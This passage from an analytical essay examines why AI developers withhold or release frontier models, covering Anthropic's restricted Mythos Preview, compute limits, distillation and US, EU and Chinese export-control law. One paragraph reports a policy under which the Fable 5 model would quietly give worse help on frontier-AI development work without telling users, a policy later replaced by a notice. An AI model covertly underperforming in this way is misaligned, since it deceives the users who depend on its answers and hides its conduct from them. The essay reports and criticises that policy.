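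Mistral's record is a better test because the company has both withheld and published the weights of its Large models. In February 2024 it launched Mistral Large only as a hosted model, with a deal to distribute it through Microsoft's cloud, and ranked it second only to GPT-4 among models available through an API. In December 2025, when it was much further behind the leaders, it published the weights of Mistral Large 3 under a permissive licence. The later model was far more capable, so absolute capability cannot explain the change. Mistral's market position can explain it, but so can lower marginal risk, because other companies had published strong models in the meantime. Alibaba published most of its Qwen models in 2025 but offered the largest, Qwen3-Max, only as a hosted service.

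### Was Mythos Preview withheld for publicity?

Critics suspected a sales pitch before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Material leaked in March 2026 described it as by far the company's most powerful model. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New Model Is So Scarily Powerful It Won’t Be Released* recalls that one of the site's writers thought the leak followed the "classic AI company playbook" of advertising a model's power by talking up its dangers. It also points out that three of Anthropic's founders, including chief executive Dario Amodei, were at OpenAI when it withheld GPT-2.

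The security expert Bruce Schneier called the launch "very much a PR play", but added that the people panicking about its implications were right, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect a FreeBSD operating system flaw that Anthropic had credited to Mythos Preview. His result weakens the claim that only a frontier model could have noticed the flaw. But Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found the flaw, written a working exploit and documented it without human help, which is much more than detection.

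Outside testing suggests that the danger is not mainly a marketing invention. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the institute's simulated attack on a company network. AI executives were also warning of danger before they had anything to sell. In 2015, five years before OpenAI's first product, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, as Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* recounts.

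Project Glasswing's design also had a close precedent in safety policy, from Anthropic's main competitor. In its 2024 comment, OpenAI had suggested that a developer with a severely dangerous model should warn infrastructure providers or limit access through its API, so that defenders had time to prepare. It compared this to security researchers keeping a flaw secret until the maker has fixed it. Publicity also helped defenders prepare, since organisations outside the programme needed to know that they should patch faster.

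Anthropic may still have benefited from the attention. Three weeks after the announcement, The Next Web reported that the company was considering investment offers that valued it at more than $900 billion. A marketing motive probably explains part of how loudly Anthropic described the danger. It does less to explain why the company refused to sell the model, because Anthropic could have publicized the danger and sold the model anyway.

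### Was Anthropic short of computing power?

A company that runs out of chips has a financial reason to restrict its best model. Stratechery explains this in terms of opportunity cost, the value of what the company could otherwise have done with the same hardware. Microsoft's cloud business, for example, fell short of investors' expectations in one quarter because the company had used new chips for its own products and staff. Its finance chief said cloud growth would have passed 40% if all the new chips had gone to customers.

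Anthropic was in a similar position in April 2026. Users were complaining that it had made Claude worse to save capacity. Many of them paid a flat subscription, so each additional request cost Anthropic money without adding revenue. Opening Mythos Preview to these users would have strained the system further. Only about 50 partners had access, including large banks and software companies, and they could pay by the token.

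Later events support the claim that capacity was tight. An unnamed official told the Wall Street Journal that the White House objected to Anthropic's plan to expand the programme to 120 organisations, partly over misuse and partly because Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without slowing the government's own access. The government had an interest in protecting that access, but as a customer it also had some knowledge of the service. The Next Web also reported that Anthropic was raising funds partly to pay for more capacity.

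Amodei denied that Anthropic had planned badly. In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), an interview with Bloomberg's Emily Chang, he said the company had prepared for tenfold growth in a year. Revenue then more than tripled in one quarter, a pace that would multiply it about eightyfold over a year. He thought a company with enough demand could usually find more chips, though it might take a month or two. Mythos Preview stayed restricted for nine weeks before Anthropic offered Fable 5 to everyone, so the timing fits the theory fairly well.

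It also fits the official reason, because Anthropic spent those weeks building safeguards against hacking requests. Two things suggest that a chip shortage wasn't the whole explanation. Anthropic limited its partners to cybersecurity work, and a shortage alone would have given it no reason to restrict how they used the model. It could also have rationed the model by price, leaving it out of subscriptions and selling it to anyone else willing to pay. It had already set a price for partners of $25 per million input tokens, two and a half times the $10 that Fortune (2026) reported for Fable 5 in June.

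Amodei told Chang that withholding the model had hurt Anthropic commercially. How much it hurt depends on how short of chips the company was. If Anthropic had idle chips, it lost the revenue from every customer it turned away. If its chips were all busy, it lost only the difference between what Mythos Preview would have earned on them and what its other models did earn. The rise in demand that Amodei described suggests that Anthropic was closer to the second situation.

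Competition from OpenAI made waiting more expensive. GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on one simulated attack, had been on sale for almost seven weeks when Fable 5 appeared. A company that restricted its model only while it was safely ahead of competitors should have released Fable 5 sooner, unless it lacked the chips to run it.

### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can also distill a rival's hosted model by sending it many requests and training on the answers, which gives the competitor some of the model's abilities for a fraction of the original cost.

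Stratechery quotes Anthropic's accusation that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude, exchanging more than 16 million messages with it. All three companies publish open-weight models, which compete with Anthropic on price. Limiting Mythos Preview to a few dozen known organisations made it much harder to copy, and the essay counts this among the commercial benefits of the restriction.

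Preventing distillation also helps safety, because a distilled copy has some of the original's abilities but isn't monitored by the original's developer. But this would be a reason to keep a model restricted for as long as it was ahead of competitors' models, and Anthropic released the restricted model's successor to the public in June. Protection from copying was probably a benefit of the decision rather than its main cause.

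Axios reported that the publicly released Fable 5 passed requests that looked like distillation to the weaker Opus 4.8, as it did with risky questions about hacking, biology and chemistry. So Anthropic treated a threat to its business the same way as threats to the public.

Anthropic went further with requests for help building frontier language models. According to a passage of the system card quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, Fable 5 would give worse help with such work without telling the user. Anthropic planned to do this by, for example, rewriting the prompt or steering the model's internal activity, and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It said it did not want to speed up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. After criticism, it changed the policy so that Opus 4.8 handles these requests and the user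 gets a notice.

Anthropic uses its own models to speed up its research, so its reason holds only if AI development is safer when Anthropic does it than when others do. The company may well believe this, but the belief is also very convenient for it. No test of Fable 5 could show whether that belief is true.

### What restraint has cost

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, has argued that AI companies have "extremely strong commercial incentives to launch fast". In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), she warned that this puts pressure on any testing that has to happen before a release. If she is right, commercial interest should lead companies to launch hastily more often than to restrict models unnecessarily, and a company that holds back deserves some credit for acting against that interest.

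Anthropic has made several decisions that risked or lost revenue. Amodei told Chang that cutting off customers in China had cost several hundred million dollars when that was a significant share of revenue, although the ban also made it harder for Chinese rivals to distil Claude. The government labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has warned investors that customers may delay or cancel purchases as a result. That dispute was about terms of use rather than the release of a model, but it shows that Anthropic will sometimes accept a loss over a principle.

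The 30-day retention of Fable 5's data is a more mixed case. It applied even to businesses whose data Anthropic had promised not to keep. Stratechery suspects that Anthropic will eventually train on this valuable data, although the company said it would not. So far the policy seems to have lost it business. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists it among the reasons Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter, when revenue still grew 45% to $16.8 billion.

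Keeping a model inside the company is harder to count as a sacrifice. In August 2026 Anthropic said it had no plans to release "Model 2", an internal model that appeared stronger than Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It was not slowing development more broadly. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, which the company tells investors it must do to avoid losing to its rivals. A company with that plan and too few chips may gain the most from a new model by giving it to its own researchers.

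### The stock-market listing

Anthropic's planned listing gives it new reasons to sell widely. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially filed draft papers for the listing, and released Fable 5 eight days later. The timing is weak evidence that the listing prompted the release, because the company had already said in May that a general release was coming. The longer-term pressure from its commitments to buy computing power is probably more important. Mowshowitz puts these commitments at roughly $800 billion, or about 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic can meet them only if sales keep growing very quickly.

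Anthropic's legal structure is supposed to counter this pressure. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake, chooses a majority of the board. A special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Ordinary investors therefore can't easily force the company to release a model, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount the stock for that reason. But on Mowshowitz's reading, the founders can overrule the Trust if they have the employees' support, so the protection depends heavily on the founders.

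The filing is useful evidence on whether talk of danger is marketing, because it was written for people deciding whether to buy the stock. Nolan was struck by how far Anthropic went in warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz, who follows the company closely, thought Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, to sound like a normal business. If talk of danger were simply good for sales, Anthropic would have had little reason to tone it down for investors.

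Mowshowitz also understood from the filing that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. A month later, with its listing still ahead, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models anyway. A wish to please new shareholders does not easily explain that decision.

### What investors make of openness

Björkegren cites two studies that found people could use open-weight models for 70 to 90% less than closed models of equal ability. One of them also found that open and closed models gained and lost market share as their prices and abilities changed, which suggests that they compete for the same customers. A leading company could therefore lose a great deal of business when somebody releases an open-weight equivalent of its model.

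Björkegren looked for the effect in the bond market. Long-term interest rates partly reflect what investors expect of the future. In theory, people who expect either great abundance or extinction have less reason to save, so governments and companies that want to borrow have to offer higher rates. An earlier study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that yields, the returns on US government bonds, tended to fall around the launch of major AI models, almost all of which were closed.

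Björkegren added more open models, for a total of 23 open and 24 closed releases between late 2022 and August 2025, and compared yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after it. Because many of these periods overlapped, he used a regression that splits each day's change in yield into a general trend and an effect for each day before or after a release, estimated separately for open and closed models. Adding up the daily effects gives the total movement.

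Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones, so the movements roughly cancelled out when all releases were pooled. The difference between the two groups was statistically strong, but the rise around open releases was less certain and in some checks was hard to distinguish from the trend. Neither a model's test scores nor its distance from the frontier explained the pattern. Among open models, whether the developer was Chinese made no clear difference.

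The results suggest that investors care whether a company publishes a model's weights, as well as how good the model is, but they don't show why. Open models might lead more firms to borrow money for their own AI systems, or investors might expect the gains to spread more widely. Investors might also think that open models make catastrophe more likely. The method also assumes that the timing of releases does not coincide with other news affecting bonds. With only 47 releases, some very close together, as gpt-oss and GPT-5 were, a few coincidences could affect the results.

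Changes in the share prices of companies that sell closed models around open releases would be more relevant to the question of motive. Björkegren found hints that American technology shares did worse around open releases in 2023 and 2024, but the estimates were too noisy to support a conclusion. Even a clear result would show what investors believed, and executives may have decided for other reasons.

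### What public statements leave out

A company knows things about its release decisions that outsiders don't, such as how many chips were free, what each request cost to serve, how much revenue it expected from a wider launch and when it thought a rival would catch up. It also knows whether a worrying test result came before the decision or turned up while staff were writing the justification. Developers publish test scores and descriptions of safeguards much more readily than any of this, so the public record would contain more about safety than about commercial interest even if the two had carried equal weight.

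Sincere concern about danger doesn't rule out commercial motives either. Stratechery accepts that Anthropic's leaders believe what they say about danger, and argues that this sincerity makes the company effective because its policies so often benefit its business too. Amodei describes this overlap more favorably. He told Chang that Anthropic deliberately chose to sell mainly to businesses because a company whose business model conflicts with its values will end up betraying those values or becoming irrelevant. If that choice worked, outsiders will rarely see Anthropic's values conflict with its commercial interests.

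Stratechery makes a testable prediction that Anthropic will restrict its API over time and offer its best abilities through its own products for particular kinds of work, citing safety. It expects this because a company that controls the product is harder to replace than one that supplies a model to other people's software. If Anthropic makes this change after finding a hazard that API safeguards can't contain, it should be able to publish the finding.

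## How export-control law defines a controllable capability

A developer can hold back a model without saying how much danger is too much, but a government that wants to stop an export must describe the item well enough for exporters to tell whether a particular machine or file needs a licence, because they can face criminal penalties for getting it wrong. *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement* (Evans, 2009) identifies three assumptions behind international controls on technology: that governments can know whom to direct them against, can control transfers between countries, and can define the items. Controlling transfers of model weights between countries is hard, and defining the weights by what they can do is even harder.

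### How an item gets onto a control list

Many countries base their lists of dual-use items on those of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that coordinates export controls on conventional weapons and related technology. Its members include the United States, Russia and most European Union countries, but not China. Decisions require consensus, so any member can block an addition to the lists. Members agreed on the current *Control Lists* in December 2025, and each country implements them itself.

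The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015) set out how members choose which dual-use items to control. An item should be a major or key element in a country's own development, production, use or improvement of military capabilities. Members then weigh four other criteria.

| Criterion | Why it matters | How the weights of a closed model fare |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign availability outside the group | A control achieves little if buyers can go elsewhere | China is not a member, and its best models are only some months behind the American ones |
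| Ability to control exports effectively | Officials must be able to notice and stop a shipment | A file can cross a border unseen, though few companies hold the most valuable ones |
| A clear and objective specification | Exporters and officials must reach the same answer | People can count the computation used in training, but a measure of dangerous ability depends on the test |
| Control by another regime | Members normally avoid duplicating other lists | The Australia Group, a separate body, handles items useful for chemical and biological weapons |

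The military test is narrower than most people's idea of a dangerous model. For example, a voice cloner that helps fraudsters steal from pensioners has little military value. The Wassenaar Arrangement also keeps a shorter Sensitive List for items directly related to advanced conventional military capabilities, and the list's criteria exclude materials and components in general commercial use.

The United States can also impose controls alone. Section 4817 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, which Congress passed in 2018, requires the president to run a continuing process to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and not already on certain other lists. Officials must consider how far foreign countries have developed the technology, how a control might affect its development in the United States, and how well a control would limit its spread abroad.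 They must also allow public comment.

Wassenaar's criteria do not include a control's effect on domestic development. That effect matters a good deal for AI, because American developers could lose foreign customers under a licence requirement while Chinese developers kept publishing their weights.

Once officials have identified a technology, the Commerce Department must normally require a licence at least for exports to countries under a US embargo, including those under only an arms embargo, such as China. The State Department must also propose that the relevant international groups list the technology. If a group has not done so after three years, the agency in charge may decide whether national security justifies keeping the American control. The Commerce Department cannot control certain material that another statute protects, such as publications and films, and it does not have to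 require a licence for a finished product that a company generally sells to its customers.

The Wassenaar criteria and the American factors help officials decide whether to control a technology, but neither sets a level of danger, so someone still has to draft an entry with a limit in it. Officials can avoid some of this work. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* points out that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), has always been able to impose its own controls for reasons of national security or foreign policy. Section 4817 itself allows interim controls "by informing a person that a license is required". BIS does this with an is-informed letter, which notifies one company about a particular export and doesn't need a general definition of the item.

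### Reading an entry

Each item on the US list has an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. For example, 3A090.a covers the most powerful AI chips. The 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components. A D instead of the A would mean software, and an E would mean technology, roughly the know-how needed to develop, make or use something. The digits 090 identify the entry, and the final letter identifies a paragraph within it.

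*The Parting Blow*, a guide to the January 2025 rules by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, gives the limits in paragraph 3A090.a. The paragraph covers a chip if its "total processing performance" is at least 4,800, or if that score is at least 1,600 and its "performance density" is at least 5.92.

An engineer can work out both numbers from a data sheet. Total processing performance is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the limit. Performance density is that score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip that scores 1,600 therefore falls under the paragraph if its area is no more than about 270 square millimetres. The density test covers small, efficient chips that a buyer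 could combine into a powerful system.

The rest of an entry lists the reasons for control, such as regional stability, and any exceptions to the licence requirement. Exporters use the reasons to look up which destinations need a licence.

The export limits on chips don't depend on what the buyer will do with the chip, which makes them easy to apply but also easy to design around. Nvidia has made several chips for China that fell just below the limits in force at the time.

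Items that are subject to the EAR but have no entry of their own are called EAR99. Exporters can send them to most places without a licence, though not to embargoed countries or for certain prohibited uses. The weights of a closed model are normally EAR99 when no entry covers them.

### What the regulations leave out

The largest gap for AI is the exclusion for published material. *§ 734.7 Published*, in the government's online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), excludes unclassified technology or software from the EAR once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example by posting a file on a public website.

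Weights that anyone may download, copy and pass on count as published, so the EAR doesn't cover them, but some releases called open may not qualify. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* notes that whether a model counts as published depends on its licence terms. The University of Washington's *Publicly Available (EAR)* guidance for its staff refers to websites "with no access controls". AlphaFold 3's weights probably don't qualify, because academics must request them. The exclusion can therefore favour less cautious developers, because a company that sends weights only to vetted foreign laboratories remains subject to the EAR, while one that posts the same weights for everybody does not.

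Under section 734.8 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), the EAR also exclude technology and software that come from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. A university group can therefore share an unfinished model with a foreign colleague before the paper appears. But if a company lends the group controlled weights, those weights stay controlled. A company laboratory that keeps its results secret cannot use the exclusion.

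US export controls also cover some transfers that never cross a border. The Export Administration Regulations (2001) defined an export to include releasing technology or software to a foreign national inside the United States. The law treats this release, called a deemed export, as an export to that person's country. The current rule covers technology and source code, and exempts permanent residents. AI companies employ many foreign researchers, so if model weights count as controlled technology, a company may need a licence before it gives one of them access to the weights.

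A hosted model raises a different problem, because the customer receives answers but never the weights. In advisory opinions since 2009, BIS has treated remote use of a computer as a service, not an export, as long as the customer does not receive controlled software or technology. An answer that contained controlled technology could still be an export. But an ordinary sale of access does not transfer the model, even if the customer is in a country that could not get a licence for the weights.

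### Lessons from earlier software controls

The government can narrow the exclusion for published material, as it did with encryption. In 1994 the State Department, which then controlled encryption as a munition, let people export a printed book by Bruce Schneier containing encryption code but not a disk with the same code. Two years later the government moved most encryption software to the Commerce Department's list. The Code of Federal Regulations (2001) still stated that BIS's general guidance on published material did not apply to this software.

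A federal appeals panel held in 1999 that encryption source code was protected speech. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before a new ruling. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption items not subject to the EAR* now lists free apps posted online as a common example of publicly available encryption outside the EAR. But the regulations still attach conditions to published encryption software, and they control files for making guns on 3D printers even after someone has posted them. Officials could write a similar rule to control published model weights. They would face a free-speech challenge, though perhaps a weaker one than in the encryption case, since people can read source code but not a file of weights.

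Export controls on hacking tools can also cover defensive work. In 2013 Wassenaar members agreed to control technology for developing "intrusion software", which defeats a computer's protections to take its data or run an outsider's commands, along with the systems used to create and deliver it. When BIS proposed its version in 2015, security researchers objected that they might need a licence to tell a foreign software company about a flaw in its own product. Members exempted "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" from the technology control in 2017, and BIS adopted the control in 2021. Whether exploit code needs a licence can therefore depend on why someone sends it. When a hosted model writes exploits, the user's purpose is often impossible to determine.

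By contrast, a control on software for analysing satellite images was too narrow. In January 2020 BIS began requiring a licence to export certain geospatial-imagery software anywhere except Canada. The rule applied only to software that trained a deep convolutional neural network and had four functions: letting users pick out objects through a graphical interface, adjusting the samples for scale, colour and rotation, training the network on them, and finding matching objects in new images. The definition was clear, but it excluded any product that lacked one of these functions. Developers have since moved much of their image analysis to other kinds of network. An entry that describes a method in this much detail can become obsolete while the ability it was meant to control keeps improving.

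BIS had an easier task with DNA because existing controls already covered the machines that assemble or synthesise genetic material, defined by the length of DNA they could make and their error rate. A new entry for software could therefore refer to equipment that exporters knew how to recognise. In 2021, after the Australia Group had agreed on the same control, BIS began controlling software for these machines if it can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequences. The entry probably does not cover Evo 2, a published model that writes DNA sequences without running any machine.

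### The 2025 control on model weights

In the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), its first attempt to define a controllable general AI model. The framework required licences for advanced chips worldwide and created an export classification, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models. The letter E in the classification put weights in the same group as know-how.

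The entry covered the weights of any model trained with 10²⁶ or more mathematical operations. BIS needed a reasonable proxy for performance, and it chose training computation because research had found that more of it generally produces a better model when the design stays the same. It said it would consider better measures if they appeared. It set the line at 10²⁶ partly because models below it were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers, so controlling them would not work. Government experts expected the next generation of models to make weapons development and other threatening activities significantly easier. According to WilmerHale, BIS did not believe that any existing model met the criteria.

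Exporters could send such weights to companies based in the United States or 18 listed partners, including Britain, Japan and Germany, under an exception with security conditions. BIS would refuse a licence by default for most other recipients. The rule also applied to weights that foreign developers trained abroad on controlled American chips. It waived the deemed-export requirement for employees of companies based in the United States or the listed partners, so American AI companies could keep their foreign researchers.

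BIS did not control published weights. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged that the benefits of such models outweighed their risks for the time being. It also imposed no new restrictions on access through an API. A company would therefore have needed a licence to send its model's weights to a firm in India, but not to publish the weights online or to sell the same firm access to the model through an API.

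A further exclusion set a minimum that rose as open models improved. This minimum was the number of training operations needed, using the most efficient published methods, to match the most advanced published model on widely used benchmarks. The entry did not cover models trained with fewer operations. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if a better one was free to download. The minimum depended on the best open model's capability, and only indirectly on its size.

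### A worked example

The technical notes to 4E091 explain how to count operations. When a simple network processes a piece of data, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working backwards to adjust the weights takes about four more. Training therefore takes about six operations for each weight and each token, or:

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

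Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a leading open model when BIS wrote the rule, had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, a little over a third of the limit.

Suppose an American company trains a closed model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens. The training takes 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ operations. The company then uses another 2 × 10²⁵ operations to improve the model's programming. Later, a rival publishes a stronger open model.

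| Stage | Operations so far | Relevant limit | Does 4E091 cover the closed model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training | 9 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | No |
| Further training | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | Yes, because later training counts too |
| A rival publishes a model that the best published methods would need 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations to match | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | No |

The last row holds only if the rival's model is hard to match with less computation. If the rival had spent 2 × 10²⁶ operations but the best published methods could match the result with 8 × 10²⁵, the floor would be 8 × 10²⁵. The company's model would still need a licence, even though somebody had published a larger one. Later improvements in training methods were not supposed to lower a floor that BIS had already worked out.

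The second row would also change if the company had started from another developer's published weights. The entry exempted models derived from published ones unless the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the operations that set the floor, whichever was higher. The company's 2 × 10²⁵ operations would have been within that allowance. BIS's introduction to the rule gives a smaller figure of 2 × 10²⁵, but the company's training would not exceed that either. The two finished models could be equally capable, but only the one built on closed weights would need a licence.

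Training data could also add to the count. If more than a tenth of the operations involved unpublished data from a single AI model, the company had to add the operations used to generate the data. If that model's weights were unpublished, it also had to add the operations used to train the model. Suppose that 4 of the 30 trillion tokens came from a closed model with a trillion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens. Training that model took 6 × 10²⁵ operations, and generating the data took about 8 × 10²⁴, at two operations per parameter for each token. The total would be roughly 1.6 × 10²⁶, so the company's model would have crossed the line before any further training. This provision stopped a developer from using a huge model to generate training data for a smaller one and then counting only the smaller one's training.

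BIS could define the controlled models by arithmetic, which was clearer than any test of hacking or biological skill could have been. But the limit on training operations did not cover some of the dangers BIS had given as reasons for the rule, such as a model trained on chemical or biological sequences that could help people without expertise make weapons. Training Evo 2, a 40-billion-parameter model, on about 9 trillion letters of DNA took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations, about a fiftieth of the limit. President Biden's 2023 order on AI had addressed this with a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but BIS did not include one in 4E091.

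The floor had a similar weakness. BIS acknowledged that companies with closed models had secret methods for getting more capability from the same computation. A company with such methods could train a model better than the best open one with fewer operations than the floor, and 4E091 would not cover it. The count also excluded the computation spent on running a model, although more of it had made Claude Mythos Preview better at hacking. Nor did the count account for safeguards, so Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have received the same classification.

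### Rescission

Companies never had to comply with 4E091. The new requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Commerce Department, by then under President Trump, announced that it would not enforce the framework and planned to rescind it. The department called the policies behind it "ill-conceived and counterproductive".

GAO, Congress's auditor, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the framework legally remained in effect a year after the announcement, because the Commerce Department had not taken the steps needed to repeal it. GAO also found that the decision not to enforce the framework was a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. So when the government restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, its regulations still defined controllable weights, but officials had orders not to enforce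 that definition.

BIS deleted 4E091 on 19 November 2026 as part of a rule about chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026). The law firm lists no replacement control on weights among the rule's main changes. The detailed definition had existed for nearly two years, but BIS had no practical experience of whether it worked.

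### European and Chinese lists

The European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation has a common control list that largely combines those of Wassenaar and the other international groups. No entry defines a general AI model by its training or ability. The list also excludes most software and technology in the public domain, meaning available without restrictions on further distribution, so published weights would generally not be controlled. Sending software electronically to someone outside the EU, or making it available to them in electronic form, counts as an export.

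National governments in the EU can require a licence for an unlisted item if they believe it may be intended for certain military uses or for weapons of mass destruction. They can do the same for surveillance tools that may be intended for internal repression or serious human-rights abuses. These powers depend on how the buyer will use the item, so officials do not need to define a dangerous level of ability in advance. But they work best when the exporter knows its customer, and a developer that publishes a model's weights does not know who will use them. A member state can also add items to its own list for reasons of public security, and several have done so for quantum computers and chipmaking equipment.

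China has controlled some AI methods by name. Its catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence, long predates modern chatbots. In August 2020 the government added several AI methods to the restricted part, including speech synthesis, interactive AI interfaces and the use of data analysis to recommend content to individuals. The United States was then pressing ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to sell the app's American business, and the entry on recommendations gave the Chinese government a say in any sale that included TikTok's algorithm.

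The catalogue describes kinds of technology and mostly sets no performance thresholds, so it doesn't go out of date as models improve. This breadth also gives officials great discretion. An ordinary recommendation system and TikTok's could both fit the descriptions, and a company can't tell from them which one the government cares about. The entries have not kept Chinese models in China. Alibaba published the weights of its Qwen3-TTS voice-cloning models in January 2026, although speech synthesis had been on the restricted list for more than five years. The 2020 entries make more sense as a way to control the sale of valuable know-how than as a test of which models are dangerous.

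### Controlling computing power instead

The rule that deleted 4E091 dealt with remote access to chips. Chinese companies that could not import the best chips had been able to rent them in other countries' data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had begun to address this in January 2026 with a rule on chip licences that required purchasers to screen their remote users. Applicants also had to list any remote users located or headquartered in eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. In November, BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a broader control on remote access to advanced chips and servers.

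Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that covered chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, or in Macau. It also needs one if the customer's parent company is based there. Morrison Foerster explains that computing becomes significant above a total processing performance of 12 million, added up across all the chips that a data centre or a group of linked ones uses for such customers. That is about 2,400 A100s. The requirement still applies if a data centre starts serving these customers after the chips arrive. Data centres that already served them above the limit have 90 days from the rule's effective date to get a licence.

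The limit is low compared with the computing power needed to train a leading model. At 16-bit precision, 12 million corresponds to a peak of 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. Chips in a large training run typically achieve perhaps 40% of their peak, or 3 × 10¹⁷ in this case. At that rate, a customer would need more than ten years to reach the 10²⁶ operations that used to define a controlled model. The rule therefore covers companies that rent chips to run models or train modest ones, as well as those trying to train leading models.

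BIS also began requiring licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the rule would bring much more scrutiny of sales to third-party data centres abroad.

BIS could restrict a remote service by setting conditions on the chips, without having to decide whether the service itself was an export. Chips also suit the Wassenaar criteria better than weights do, because they have measurable specifications, few companies make the best ones, and nobody can copy them over the internet. But the control does not depend on which model runs on the chips. If a Chinese company rents 3,000 A100s in a Malaysian data centre, the data centre's supplier needs a licence for the chips, even if the company only runs a harmless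 translation program. The rule does not apply if the company downloads a published model that is good at hacking and runs it on hardware it already owns in China.

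## The June 2026 export control on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by naming them in a letter to Anthropic. It had no definition of a dangerous AI model that it was willing to enforce. Anthropic switched both models off worldwide within hours, and the department lifted the last of its restrictions 18 days later.

### The executive order of 2 June

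Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary way for developers to consult the government about models with advanced hacking ability. The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, gave federal agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the results to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and to work with officials to select those partners. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation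 and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, notes that the May draft had allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted to cut this to 14.

The order also stated that nothing in its section on frontier models authorised a mandatory licence for releasing a new model. Officials therefore could not base a licensing system on that section, but they kept their existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department soon used one of those powers, well before the voluntary process was due to be ready.

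### From launch to shutdown

On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, for vetted users. Anthropic had told the government about the planned launch several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

But some officials already distrusted Anthropic's vetting. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts a Washington Post report that the administration had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic then said it had added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. According to the Post, the NSA was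 pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

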